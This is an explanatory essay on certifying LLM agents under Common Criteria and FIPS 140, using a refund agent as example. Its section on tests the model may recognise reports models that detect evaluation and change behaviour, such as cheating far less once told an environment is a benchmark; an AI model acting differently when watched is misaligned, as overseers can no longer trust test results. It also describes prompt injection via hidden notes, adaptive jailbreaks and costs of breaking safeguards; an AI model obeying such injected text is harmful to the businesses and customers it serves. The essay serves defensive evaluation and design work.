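There is even less evidence for SOC 2. The ideal study would compare breaches at companies with and without a report. Schoenfeld, in *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, collected a large sample of reports by hand, but studied who gets these audits and what they cost. About 29% of S&P 500 companies had one, and having one was associated with about $900,000 a year in additional audit-related fees, enough to pay for 3,000 hours of work at $300 an hour.

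Schoenfeld argues that rational managers would not pay this unless the benefits were at least as large. That may be so, but the benefit could be commercial, since a report that wins contracts is worth the money to a company even if it never prevents a breach.

The evidence is also thin for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, against which independent bodies certify companies. *Economics of Assurance* (2015), which includes a case study of the standard, concluded that the techniques used in such assessments remained "largely unstudied" as a whole, especially their economics. Simply comparing the breach rates of audited and unaudited companies would not show whether audits improve security. Schoenfeld found that companies are more likely to get a SOC audit if they manage data for corporate customers, and such companies are also more attractive to attackers.

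### What defenders can reply

Exact conformance is a good answer to part of the incentive argument. The tests are published, so a laboratory cannot attract customers by making them easier, and a rival vendor or researcher can repeat them. Pressure can still affect how carefully evaluators work and how hard they look for new vulnerabilities. According to Patel, evaluators' discretion matters most in vulnerability analysis.

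Government reviewers do sometimes push back. The revision history of one Canadian Security Target, which Patel cites, contains the entry "Expanded the TOE boundary to address certifier ORs". The TOE is the Target of Evaluation, and ORs are observation reports, which contain a reviewer's written objections. In this case a certifier got a vendor to put more of its product inside the boundary, contrary to what critics lead one to expect. This one entry does not show how often that happens.

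Evaluation also catches easily found flaws. Patel maintains that if a vendor honestly lists its product's components, the search for known vulnerabilities reliably finds the ones the product inherited from them. This is a basic check, but products have reached the market with such flaws, which are often all an attacker needs.

The most important reply is that vulnerability databases omit flaws that vendors fix before release. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, says that vendors, laboratories and agencies credited the American Common Criteria programme with uncovering flaws, which vendors then fixed, and with improving how vendors develop products. If a laboratory finds ten flaws and misses five, researchers can later count only the five it missed.

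These witnesses had an interest in the programme, and GAO also found that nobody had measured its effectiveness. GAO recommended that the programme establish performance measures and document the results. Counting the fixes made during each evaluation would be an obvious start, but the laboratories' technical reports are still confidential. A vendor that had to repair thirty security flaws can receive the same certificate as one that had to correct a version number in its manual.

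## Which assumptions of security evaluation do LLMs break?

An honest, well-funded laboratory with no wish to please the vendor would avoid most of the failures described so far. It would still have trouble evaluating the retailer's refund agent, because the methods of Common Criteria and FIPS 140 rest on assumptions that hold for routers and ciphers but not for large language models.

Randomness is the mildest of several problems that people often group under "non-deterministic" when they explain why LLMs are hard to evaluate. FIPS 140 has a working method for evaluating entropy sources, which are designed to produce unpredictable output. An LLM that always gave the same answer to the same email would still be very hard to evaluate.

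### Requirements that nobody can list

Evaluators work through lists, such as the twelve cipher suites in a Security Target. Patel argues that this method fails at every step for a learned component. The component's behaviour comes from training, so nobody has written down what it does, and people discover its typical failures by experimenting. Even for a classifier, which only sorts inputs into categories, Patel finds it unclear what a requirement should state.

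The refund agent's vendor could write the requirement as "The agent pays refunds only to customers who are owed one." That is the right requirement, but it is hard to check. An AES output is either right or wrong, but to judge whether an emailed request deserves a refund, somebody has to read the returns policy and the order. Two careful people might disagree about whether a kettle with a loose handle counts as damaged.

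The main obstacle to testing an LLM agent is that its response to one email is weak evidence of its response to another, rather than the number of possible emails. AES also has far too many possible inputs to test, but a small sample is good evidence because a coding mistake usually spoils nearly every output. If an attacker's hidden note has ten phrases and the attacker can word each in five ways, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 possible notes, which would take 113 days to test at one a second. The agent might ignore the first thousand and follow the next. David C similarly warns against filters that block known attack phrases, since attackers can rephrase without end.

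Refusals are also harder to interpret. According to Patel, evaluators spend much of their time attempting something forbidden, such as presenting a deliberately broken certificate, and checking that the product refuses it for the right reason. A router that rejects the certificate because of an unrelated error has not passed. If the refund agent ignores the white-text note, the evaluator needs to know whether the agent would ignore any such note from a customer or only this clumsy one. A router's error code comes from the code that made the decision, but a model asked for its reason generates more text, which may not match what caused the refusal.

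### Why the same email can get two answers

The Common Criteria methodology requires evaluators to record each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it. With an LLM, the second evaluator may follow the record exactly and still get a different result.

Some of this variation is deliberate. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same answer.

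*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, in naming Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

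Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round each sum, and the order of addition can change the result. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still gives 1,230. But adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240.

The order of the additions changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and how it splits up the additions depends on the batch size. The same email can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy than when it is quiet. Usually this doesn't affect the text. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and everything the model generates afterwards builds on the token it chose.

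Thinking Machines Lab found that a model generating text always gives the same result for the same batch. This rules out a popular explanation for varying answers, that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run these models, finish parallel calculations in an unpredictable order. An evaluator cannot count on identical answers after fixing the seed, the starting value for the software's random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this removes only the deliberate randomness and leaves the effect of the batch. The number and type of GPUs can also change the answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

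Engineers can fix most of this variation in outputs. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, with code that the company had not yet optimized much. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another method, LLM-42, which checks generated text and redoes parts where necessary. Only requests that need exact repetition need the extra computation. The paper calls exact reproducibility a tractable engineering problem, which seems right.

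Deterministic inference (running a trained model so that the same input always gives the same output) would again let the vendor and the certifier reproduce a failure that an evaluator found, such as an email that extracted $100, provided they used the same hardware and software versions.

Making an LLM deterministic would not help anyone predict its answer to an email that the evaluator never sent, because changing even a name or a comma makes a new input. Determinism also helps attackers, since a malicious note that works once will work again whenever the rest of the text is the same. If the vendor turned determinism on for the laboratory but left the usual randomness on for customers, the certificate would cover a configuration that no customer used.

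### One channel for instructions and data

Security engineers have dealt with instructions hidden in user input before, and the best-known case is SQL injection. Programs query databases in SQL, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever the user typed into its query. If a customer types a fragment of SQL where a shop's website expects an order number, the database may run the fragment as a command and return everybody's orders.

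The fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the value separately, and the database never treats that value as a command. An evaluator can read the source code and check that every query works this way. SQL injection is nearly thirty years old. It peaked around 2010, and David C observes that it is now rare on websites.

In the same post, from December 2025, David C calls it dangerous to treat prompt injection as another version of this problem. A parameterised query works because a database handles commands and values differently, whereas a model receives one sequence of tokens. A label that the vendor adds, such as "the customer's email begins here", is more text in that sequence, and an attacker can write a fake label that ends the email. Vendors can make injections less likely to succeed by training a model to favour their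 own instructions, marking untrusted passages or scanning for attacks, but the model still receives instructions and data in the same sequence. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

David C instead describes an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves. The refund agent fits this description because it can issue refunds and a customer cannot. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but for LLMs David C advises limiting the damage, and considering not using one where the remaining risk is intolerable.

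This is one expert's forecast, and someone may yet build a model with a real boundary between instructions and data. For now, an evaluator has no boundary to inspect and can only try attacks and measure how often they succeed.

Common Criteria does not require a perfect defence, but a product can still fail because of one easy attack. Suppose a customer with no special skills spends an afternoon writing an email whose hidden instructions work, using an ordinary laptop and public information, and can send as many emails as they like. That attack scores zero on all five factors in the 2022 methodology, so the product fails at every level, including EAL1, if its Security Target contains a claim that the attack defeats. A vendor that promises to resist hidden instructions therefore risks failing the evaluation, but can avoid the question by assuming honest senders instead.

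### A component on somebody else's servers

A FIPS 140 laboratory can read a cryptographic module's source code, and a Common Criteria evaluator has the router itself to test. The refund agent's vendor rents its model, so neither the vendor nor the evaluator has a copy to examine.

Evaluators cannot tell exactly what they are testing from the model's name alone. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the same open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, has performed differently depending on which company hosted it. Possible reasons include the template each host wraps around a request and quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. In the paper's experiments, thousands of requests sent to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds still produced outputs that diverged, though only at a small number of tokens.

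Evaluators have faced a milder form of this problem with random numbers. Patel describes vendors whose noise source is inside a chip they license from a supplier that refuses to document it. On a rented virtual machine, randomness passes through layers of software and hardware that the customer cannot inspect. The vendor may then be unable to say where the randomness physically comes from, which is the first question in an entropy assessment. Patel treats this as unsolved for cloud products, even though an entropy source is far simpler than an LLM.

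This is the easiest of the broken assumptions to repair, because the obstacle is commercial. The vendor could run an open-weight model on its own servers and give the evaluator the files. The evaluator could then hold the version constant and examine the model's internal calculations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need such access to detect behaviour such as deception, because testing from the outside is becoming less reliable.

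Access to a model's files doesn't by itself let an evaluator understand how the model works, though. The files contain billions of numbers, and no particular one of them contains the rule about late returns. With a cipher's source code, the evaluator can compare each step with the published standard.

### Tests that the model may recognise

Evaluators also assume that a product behaves the same in the laboratory as in use. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK AI Security Institute found in a pre-release test that in 96% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

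A model can consider whether it is being tested and still behave the same way. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports more direct evidence of an effect on behaviour, from Anthropic's documentation of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states during audits, and a judge scored the transcripts. In 43% of them, the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

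peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured a change in behaviour. The experiment put Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line to the prompt, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). This was a couple of days' work on one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

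Tests can also make models look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations at OpenAI with similar decisions in real use, and all six succeeded less often in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure had a large effect, and a false objective shifted the results in the opposite direction from the true one. These results may be compatible with peralice's, since peralice's added line came close to naming the objective.

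A test of the retailer's system could therefore err in either direction. Suppose the evaluator sends 500 emails in one afternoon, all about kettles and all with order numbers from a test database. The model might treat them with more suspicion than real mail, or as an exercise in which a refund costs nobody anything. With a router, this doubt arises only if somebody has programmed it to detect a laboratory. The evaluator could make the test more realistic by planting hidden notes in copies of genuine emails. None of the cited experiments involved customer service, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

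### The entropy source, condition by condition

The FIPS 140 method for entropy sources depends on conditions that the refund agent's model meets only in part.

| Condition | Entropy source | The refund agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can explain the unpredictability | The vendor explains the physics or the design, and the laboratory checks it | Holds for variation between identical runs; fails for why one email gets a refund and another does not |
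| The tester can collect raw output | Required, before any conditioning | Holds for the model's text; usually fails for the calculations behind a rented model |
| Separate starts give comparable samples | The restart test checks this | Mostly holds, if each email starts a fresh request |
| Behaviour is stable over time | The vendor must show it, and health tests watch for changes | Holds for a fixed copy with fixed settings; the vendor cannot ensure it for a rented model |
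| One number measures what matters | Min-entropy | Fails: wrong refunds, leaked addresses and false promises need separate measures |
| No outsider chooses the inputs | The vendor shields the noise source | Fails: outsiders write every email |
| Faults show up in the output | A stuck source repeats itself | Partly holds: a flood of refunds would stand out, but a single fraudulent one looks like any other |

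Randomness is the best-understood part of an LLM's behavior. Engineers can trace differences between two runs to random sampling or to how requests were batched, but they cannot explain the model's response to a new email the way a vendor can explain the behavior of a ring oscillator.

The failure of the condition about outsiders matters most, because it also undermines the sampling. A million samples can characterise a noise source because nobody is searching for its worst output. In slides on a 2016 draft of the entropy standard, Kelsey explains that samples are independent and identically distributed when no sample depends on the others or on its position in the sequence. An evaluator who sends one email a thousand times could come close to this, but a month of real emails would not, because attackers reuse wording that works.

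Many widely used entropy sources, including Linux's built-in /dev/random, cannot be validated against the entropy standard, according to SafeLogic's *Introduction to the SP 800-90 Series Requirements on Random Number Generation*. SafeLogic sells cryptographic software, so it has an interest in making validation sound difficult. Still, a scheme can refuse to validate a widely used component. Under a comparable rule for LLMs, the model could not be validated as a security function, however well it performed on average.

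### What evaluators can still check

Most of the refund agent is ordinary software, and the older methods work as well on it as they do on a router.

Access control is the best example. An evaluator can list every tool that the agent's account may call and confirm that the account cannot change prices or open staff records. The evaluator can also test the refund limit exactly, by requesting $100.00, $100.01, a negative sum and two refunds on one order. A script can make these requests in place of the model, so the evaluator doesn't have to find prompts that cause the model to make them. These tests don't show whether a customer is owed a refund, but they do establish the most that one bad request can cost.

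Logging is testable too. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Attackers will probably have to refine their wording over several attempts, so failed tool calls can give early warning. An evaluator can send a harmless imitation of an attack and check whether it appears in the log and whether the vendor responds.

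Supply-chain checks also carry over. The agent uses libraries to connect to the model, read emails and search documents. The usual search for known flaws covers these libraries if the vendor lists them all. If the vendor runs an open-weight model itself, the list can include a checksum, a short code computed from the model's files. A matching checksum shows that the files are the ones the laboratory examined, but it doesn't show how the model will respond to an email.

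Finally, an evaluator can check the configuration. Patel suggests that certified devices should have a command that reports whether they are still in the configuration the laboratory evaluated. Cryptographic modules have had a similar indicator for years. The refund agent could report its refund limit, tools, model name and version, temperature setting and a checksum of its system prompt. The prompt is included because adding a single sentence, such as "Always put the customer first", could change which refunds the agent pays.

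## What can testing prove about a system whose answers vary?

With a tested refund limit and a checksum of the system prompt, the retailer knows which refund agent it is running and the most that one bad request can cost, but not how often the agent will pay refunds that aren't owed. To find that out, an evaluator has to send the agent emails and count its mistakes.

### Five thousand clean tests

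Suppose the evaluator sends 5,000 emails and the agent handles every one correctly. If the agent really fails on a proportion p of emails, and the tests are independent, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator finds the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When no test fails, the 95% upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still consistent with the results. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. After 5,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.06%. At 100,000 emails a month, the agent could still pay an average of 60 wrong refunds a month, worth up to $6,000.

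| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that allows in 100,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

A claim ten times as strong needs ten times as many tests. Software can send 30,000 emails overnight, so the main obstacle is getting through them without a failure, which is hard even for a good product. An agent that fails on exactly 0.01% of emails would average three failures in 30,000 tests and would have a 5% chance of none. An agent ten times better would still fail at least once in about a quarter of such runs. The evaluator can allow for failures by running more tests. Supporting the same 0.01% claim takes about 47,000 tests in total if one fails, and about 105,000 if five fail.

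Someone also has to mark the answers. If the marker notices only half of the wrong refunds, the bound from 5,000 apparently clean tests doubles to 0.12%.

The calculation assumes a single run with fresh emails. An agent that fails once in 1,000 emails has a 5% chance of passing a scheme that requires 3,000 clean tests. If the vendor can retry without disclosing failures, the chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts is 51%, and a vendor that picks its own laboratory could spread the attempts over several. Reusing emails after a repair also weakens the result. If the agent fails on two emails, the engineers fix those two, and the evaluator resends the same 5,000, a clean result is weak evidence of how the agent handles other emails.

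### Ordinary mail and hostile mail

The bound holds only for emails like the ones in the test. If one in 1,000 of the retailer's past emails carries hidden instructions, a random sample of 5,000 will contain about five attacks. An agent that falls for 45% of such attacks could still resist all five.

The evaluator therefore has to count attacks separately and needs far more of them than the archive holds. Evaluators usually write some templates and send each many times, but this makes the tests less independent.

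Suppose there are 100 attack templates and the evaluator sends each 50 times. An agent that ignores a template once will probably ignore it again, so the fiftieth copy adds little. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if results for the same template are no more alike than results for different ones, and 1 if all 50 always agree. With m tests per template, n tests are worth roughly

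n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, that is 5,000 / 25.5, or about 196 tests, and the upper bound rises from 0.06% to 1.5%.

| Correlation within a template | Equivalent independent tests | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 0.09 | 924 | 0.32% |
| 0.2 | 463 | 0.65% |
| 0.5 | 196 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.95% |

The formula is only an approximation when failures are rare. A clean run also gives the evaluator no way to estimate ρ, because every result is the same, so the figure has to come from other experiments. (AISI, as the UK AI Security Institute is known, has published a statistical framework called HiBayES for tests with this kind of grouping.)

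For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They put each question to 18 models six times. Among the twelve best models, the correlation within a family was 0.09 to 0.20, so a model that failed one version often passed the others. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers.

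Repeating an identical question was less informative than rewording it, because a model that got it wrong often got it wrong all six times. An evaluator who can run 5,000 tests would therefore learn more from 50 rewordings of each template than from 50 copies. The exact correlations may not carry over to the refund agent, since the questions were puzzles and the researchers kept only those that at least one model had failed.

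### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues were mainly interested in consistency. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would make no mistakes in sixteen tries at a family, four at each of its four versions. The average for the same five models was 85.8%.

Small differences on single tries became large ones on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on whole families (63.0% against 92.4%). The drop from single tries to whole families would have been larger if failures were random. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 95.6% of single tries, and sixteen independent answers at that rate would all be correct only 49% of the time. It actually got 80.5% of whole families right, because its mistakes were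 concentrated on particular questions.

The people who write to the refund agent can also try more than once. Suppose an attack works once in 1,000 tries. Over 1,000 tries, it succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

and over 3,000 tries with probability 95%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so a failure rate that looks negligible to an evaluator may be a sound business for a thief. If the vendor has made the model deterministic, identical emails will get identical answers and the thief has to vary the wording.

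Repetition also helps the evaluator, because a certifier who cannot reproduce one answer can still reproduce a rate. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of individual tests had the same verdict in all three runs, but the models' overall scores from one run agreed almost perfectly with their scores from another (a correlation of at least 0.98). If one laboratory counts 50 failures in 5,000 emails and a second counts 62, the difference is well within what chance would produce.

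### An attacker does not draw at random

These bounds all describe an average over the emails the evaluator might have picked. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps adjusting the attack until it works, so the attacker's emails come from a different distribution.

The hidden note with ten phrases and five wordings of each has 9,765,625 versions. If ten of them work, an evaluator who tries 5,000 at random has about a 0.5% chance of finding one and will almost certainly report no failures. The bound of 0.06% would be correct, since the true failure rate over all versions is about one in a million. But an attacker who finds a working version, perhaps by noticing which wordings come close, will send that one every time, and the failure rate for those emails will be close to 100%.

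*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically tested against a fixed list of attacks or used methods that took no account of the defence. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time. Against two of the prompt injection defences, the success rate was as low as 1% with the standard list and above 95% with adaptive attacks. If a thief sent the retailer 1,000 malicious emails, the retailer would lose $1,000 at the lower rate and more than $95,000 at the higher one.

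Nasr and colleagues used plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence does not offer real security if a cluster of ordinary hardware can beat it in a day. That is stricter than Common Criteria, under which a product can pass at the lower levels even if an expert could break it in a month. Someone trying to steal $100 refunds may put in less effort than a team from several leading AI laboratories. Still, their results are a good reason not to accept a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks as evidence that a product resists attack.

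AI companies still publish such rates. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need 26 attempts for a 90% chance of getting through, while the older model would take five. The percentages do not show how much an attacker could improve those odds by learning from each refusal.

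### Forecasting the worst email

A test that records only whether an agent paid or refused leaves out how likely it was to pay. An agent that refuses an emailed payment request today may have a one-in-500 chance of paying if the same email arrives again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

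One method is to measure the chance that each test input produces a given bad output, then look at the inputs with the highest chances. As the number of inputs grows, the highest chance rises in a fairly regular way. If that chance is written as 10^−k, the method models k as shrinking by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst email in 100 would succeed one time in a million (k = 6) and the worst in 1,000 one time in 10,000 (k = 4). k falls by a factor of 1.5, so the evaluator can continue the series by dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase in the number of emails.

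| Number of emails | k | Chance that the worst one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Using 1,000 emails, none of which was likely to extract a refund, the evaluator would predict that a month's mail will include one that gets a refund about once in 60 tries. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten highest results, not just two.

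They tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is crude, but a simpler statistical model did worse. Underestimates are the errors that matter for a certificate, and across their tests of the worst query, their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler model.

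The refund agent suits this method in one respect, because a refund request has a fixed format and the evaluator could calculate its probability directly. That requires access to the model's token probabilities, which the company renting out the model may not provide. Without that access, the evaluator has to send each email many times. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment, collecting at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. However, 100 answers will usually miss an output that has a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing.

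The forecast also depends on future emails resembling the tested ones. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt, and they checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. The method is therefore better at predicting what will go wrong as ordinary traffic grows than at predicting what a determined attacker will find.

### Proof against small changes

A mathematical proof can replace sampling for one narrow kind of attack, in which the attacker changes the input within a stated limit. The proof shows that no such change can alter the program's verdict, a guarantee called certified robustness.

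Suppose the refund agent has a filter for suspicious emails that correctly flags a known attack of 200 words. The vendor wants to be sure that a thief cannot get the same email through by replacing a few words. The software makes many copies of the email, each showing 20 randomly chosen words and hiding the rest. The filter judges every copy, and the majority verdict determines whether the email is flagged. Suppose the filter flags 85% of the copies.

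A swapped word can affect only the copies in which it is visible. If the thief replaces four words, about 34.6% of the copies will show at least one of them. Even if the filter gets all of those wrong, it will still flag at least 85 − 34.6 = 50.4% of the copies, a majority. With five swapped words, 41.3% of the copies are affected and the guaranteed share falls to 43.7%, so the proof covers any four replacements but no more.

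This guarantee holds against adaptive attackers, and none of the testing methods can offer that. But a thief can write a new email from scratch instead of starting from a known attack. The proof also shows only that the verdict will stay the same, so it equally protects an email that the filter wrongly passes. And a filter that sees a tenth of each email will make more mistakes with ordinary customers. Certified robustness could support a narrow claim about a filter, but the retailer is worried about attacks in any wording.

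### Measuring the effort

Testers can usually break a model's safeguards eventually, so some now report how long it took. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden requests, in this case about biological weapons and similar dangers. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for the first model, using a flaw that was already public, while the second model took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

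Measuring the effort an attack takes fits how security evaluators think better than a percentage does, since Common Criteria also grades attacks by effort. But its attack-potential scale gives surprising results. The table assumes public information and unlimited access, which both score 0. It also includes two invented cases based on OpenAI's figure of more than 700,000 GPU hours that it spent searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

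| Successful attack | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 10 minutes | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 (Basic) |
| Expert, seven hours | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 (Basic) |
| Expert, 700,000 GPU hours on 10,000 chips (three days) | 1 | 6 | 4 | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) |
| Expert, 700,000 GPU hours on 1,000 chips (29 days) | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 (Moderate) |

Any attack that takes up to a day scores 0 for time, so a fortyfold increase in effort does not change the score. To get from 6 to 10 points on time alone, the safeguards would have to hold off an expert for more than two weeks. Both models would fail at every assurance level if their Security Targets claimed resistance to such attacks. At the high end of the scale, the same amount of computing earns different scores depending on how many chips the attacker uses at once.

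The nonprofit FAR.AI measures resistance to jailbreaks in dollars. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated attacks on four models in July 2026 and estimated what a universal jailbreak would cost to find. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost above $14,000. A dollar estimate combines labour and computing, which the Common Criteria table scores separately, but it depends on the attack tools used. FAR.AI warns that skilled attackers who build on what works could probably find far more jailbreaks, and that a good result is "not a certificate of safety".

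Chance is less of a problem for the scale, because the Common Criteria methodology already handles attacks that succeed only sometimes. In its example of guessing a numeric code, it counts the tries an attacker needs on average. If an injected note works once in 1,000 emails, a script can exploit it in a few minutes, so the evaluator can score it like any other attack.

Reuse fits the scoring less well, because a jailbreak is only text and its score drops as soon as somebody shares it. Access is also hard to score. A thief could rent the model that the refund agent's vendor uses and practise on it for weeks before emailing the retailer, but would have to guess the vendor's system prompt and filters.

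The number of hours also depends on who tried. If one team breaks a model in seven hours, a better team might need two. If nobody breaks it, a rough equivalent of the 3/n rule applies. If successes arrive at a constant average rate, 300 expert hours without a success show, at 95% confidence, that the average time to a break is at least 100 hours. At $200 an hour, that would cost $60,000. The result would apply only to experts like those who took part, and a constant rate is doubtful because people learn as they go.

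The effort needed to get past a model's safeguards varies most with what the attacker wants. Davies (2025), who works at AISI, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model held out for about five hours against requests for help with biological misuse and about ten minutes against other harmful requests. AISI attributes such gaps mostly to how much work companies put into defending each category. Vendors also can't count on a more capable model to be safer, since AISI found almost no relationship between capability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning capability explained about a tenth of the variation in resistance). None of these studies measured how long it takes to persuade a customer-service agent to hand over $100, and the five-hour figure would be a poor guess because companies have put their strongest defences around weapons.

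## Can a product be certified without trusting its model?

Measuring the refund agent's failure rate is hard, partly because an adaptive attacker looks for the rare email that works. The vendor can avoid much of this difficulty by designing the agent so that its security does not depend on the model. The evaluator then assumes the model will output whatever an attacker wants, which is prudent because the model receives instructions and data in one stream. The evaluator only has to examine the ordinary code that decides which outputs take effect.

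### The reference monitor

Security engineers have a name for such code that is much older than LLMs. A reference monitor is a checker that every action must pass through, and it allows or denies each one under fixed rules. It has to meet three classical requirements:

- Complete mediation: no action can take a route around the monitor.
- Tamper-proofness: the programs it controls cannot change the monitor or its rules.
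- Verifiability: it is simple enough for somebody to analyse and test thoroughly.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) applies these requirements to an LLM agent. Its monitor, ARM, is the only connection between the model and its tools. ARM runs as a separate process, so the agent cannot edit ARM's rules. Each request goes through four layers of deterministic checks, any of which can block it.

Complete mediation depends on how the vendor installs the monitor. If the agent's account also holds a password for the payment system, the agent can bypass even a flawless monitor. An evaluator can check for this by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to make a payment directly.

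### At most $5,000

The refund agent already has a crude monitor, the code that rejects refunds above $100. Its weakness is that a thief can collect $100 as often as the model can be fooled. The vendor could add rules and state them in the style of a Common Criteria functional requirement:

> The refund code shall pay a refund only if
> 1. the order belongs to the logged-in customer whose request the agent is handling;
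> 2. the code has not already approved a refund for that order;
> 3. the sum is more than zero and no more than $100; and
> 4. the money goes to the payment method that the customer used for the order.
>
> The code shall apply these rules to every request, whatever the model outputs.

An attacker who controls 50 orders can now take at most 50 × $100 = $5,000, no matter how many emails they send, even if every email fully subverts the model. Unlike the 3/n bound from clean tests, this bound holds against adaptive attackers, because it doesn't depend on the wording of any email.

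The first rule stops an attacker from triggering refunds on strangers' orders, which would cost the retailer money even though the refunds would go to the strangers. It requires a login because anyone can forge an email's sender.

The rules still have two gaps. A thief could buy fifty $5 spoons for $250 and get $5,000 back. Capping each refund at the price of the order would cut the maximum loss to $250. The rules also don't cover a model that misbehaves with everyone. If each of the month's 100,000 emails concerned a different order and the model always requested $100, the retailer would pay out $10 million. A daily cap on total refunds, with a person approving anything above it, would limit that loss.

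To test the requirement, the evaluator again uses a script in place of the model.

| Request from the script | Required result |
|---|---|
| $100.00 on an order with no refund | Paid |
| $100.01, $0 or −$20 | Refused |
| $10 on an order that already had a $60 refund | Refused |
| A refund on another customer's order | Refused |
| A refund to a different card | Refused |
| Two requests for one order at the same instant, repeated on 1,000 orders | Exactly one payment per order |
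| A repeat request after the payment system fails to answer | No second payment |

The last two tests cover the most likely mistakes. If two requests arrive together, the code may check both before it records a refund for the order, and so pay both. If the payment system doesn't respond, the code has no way to determine whether the money was sent. *Agenra* (2026) describes another monitor for agents, which handles this case by counting an approved attempt against the quota even if the outcome is unknown. Under that rule, an honest customer whose payment failed would have to wait for a member of staff.

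As with cipher tests under FIPS 140, each test has one correct result.

### Six design patterns

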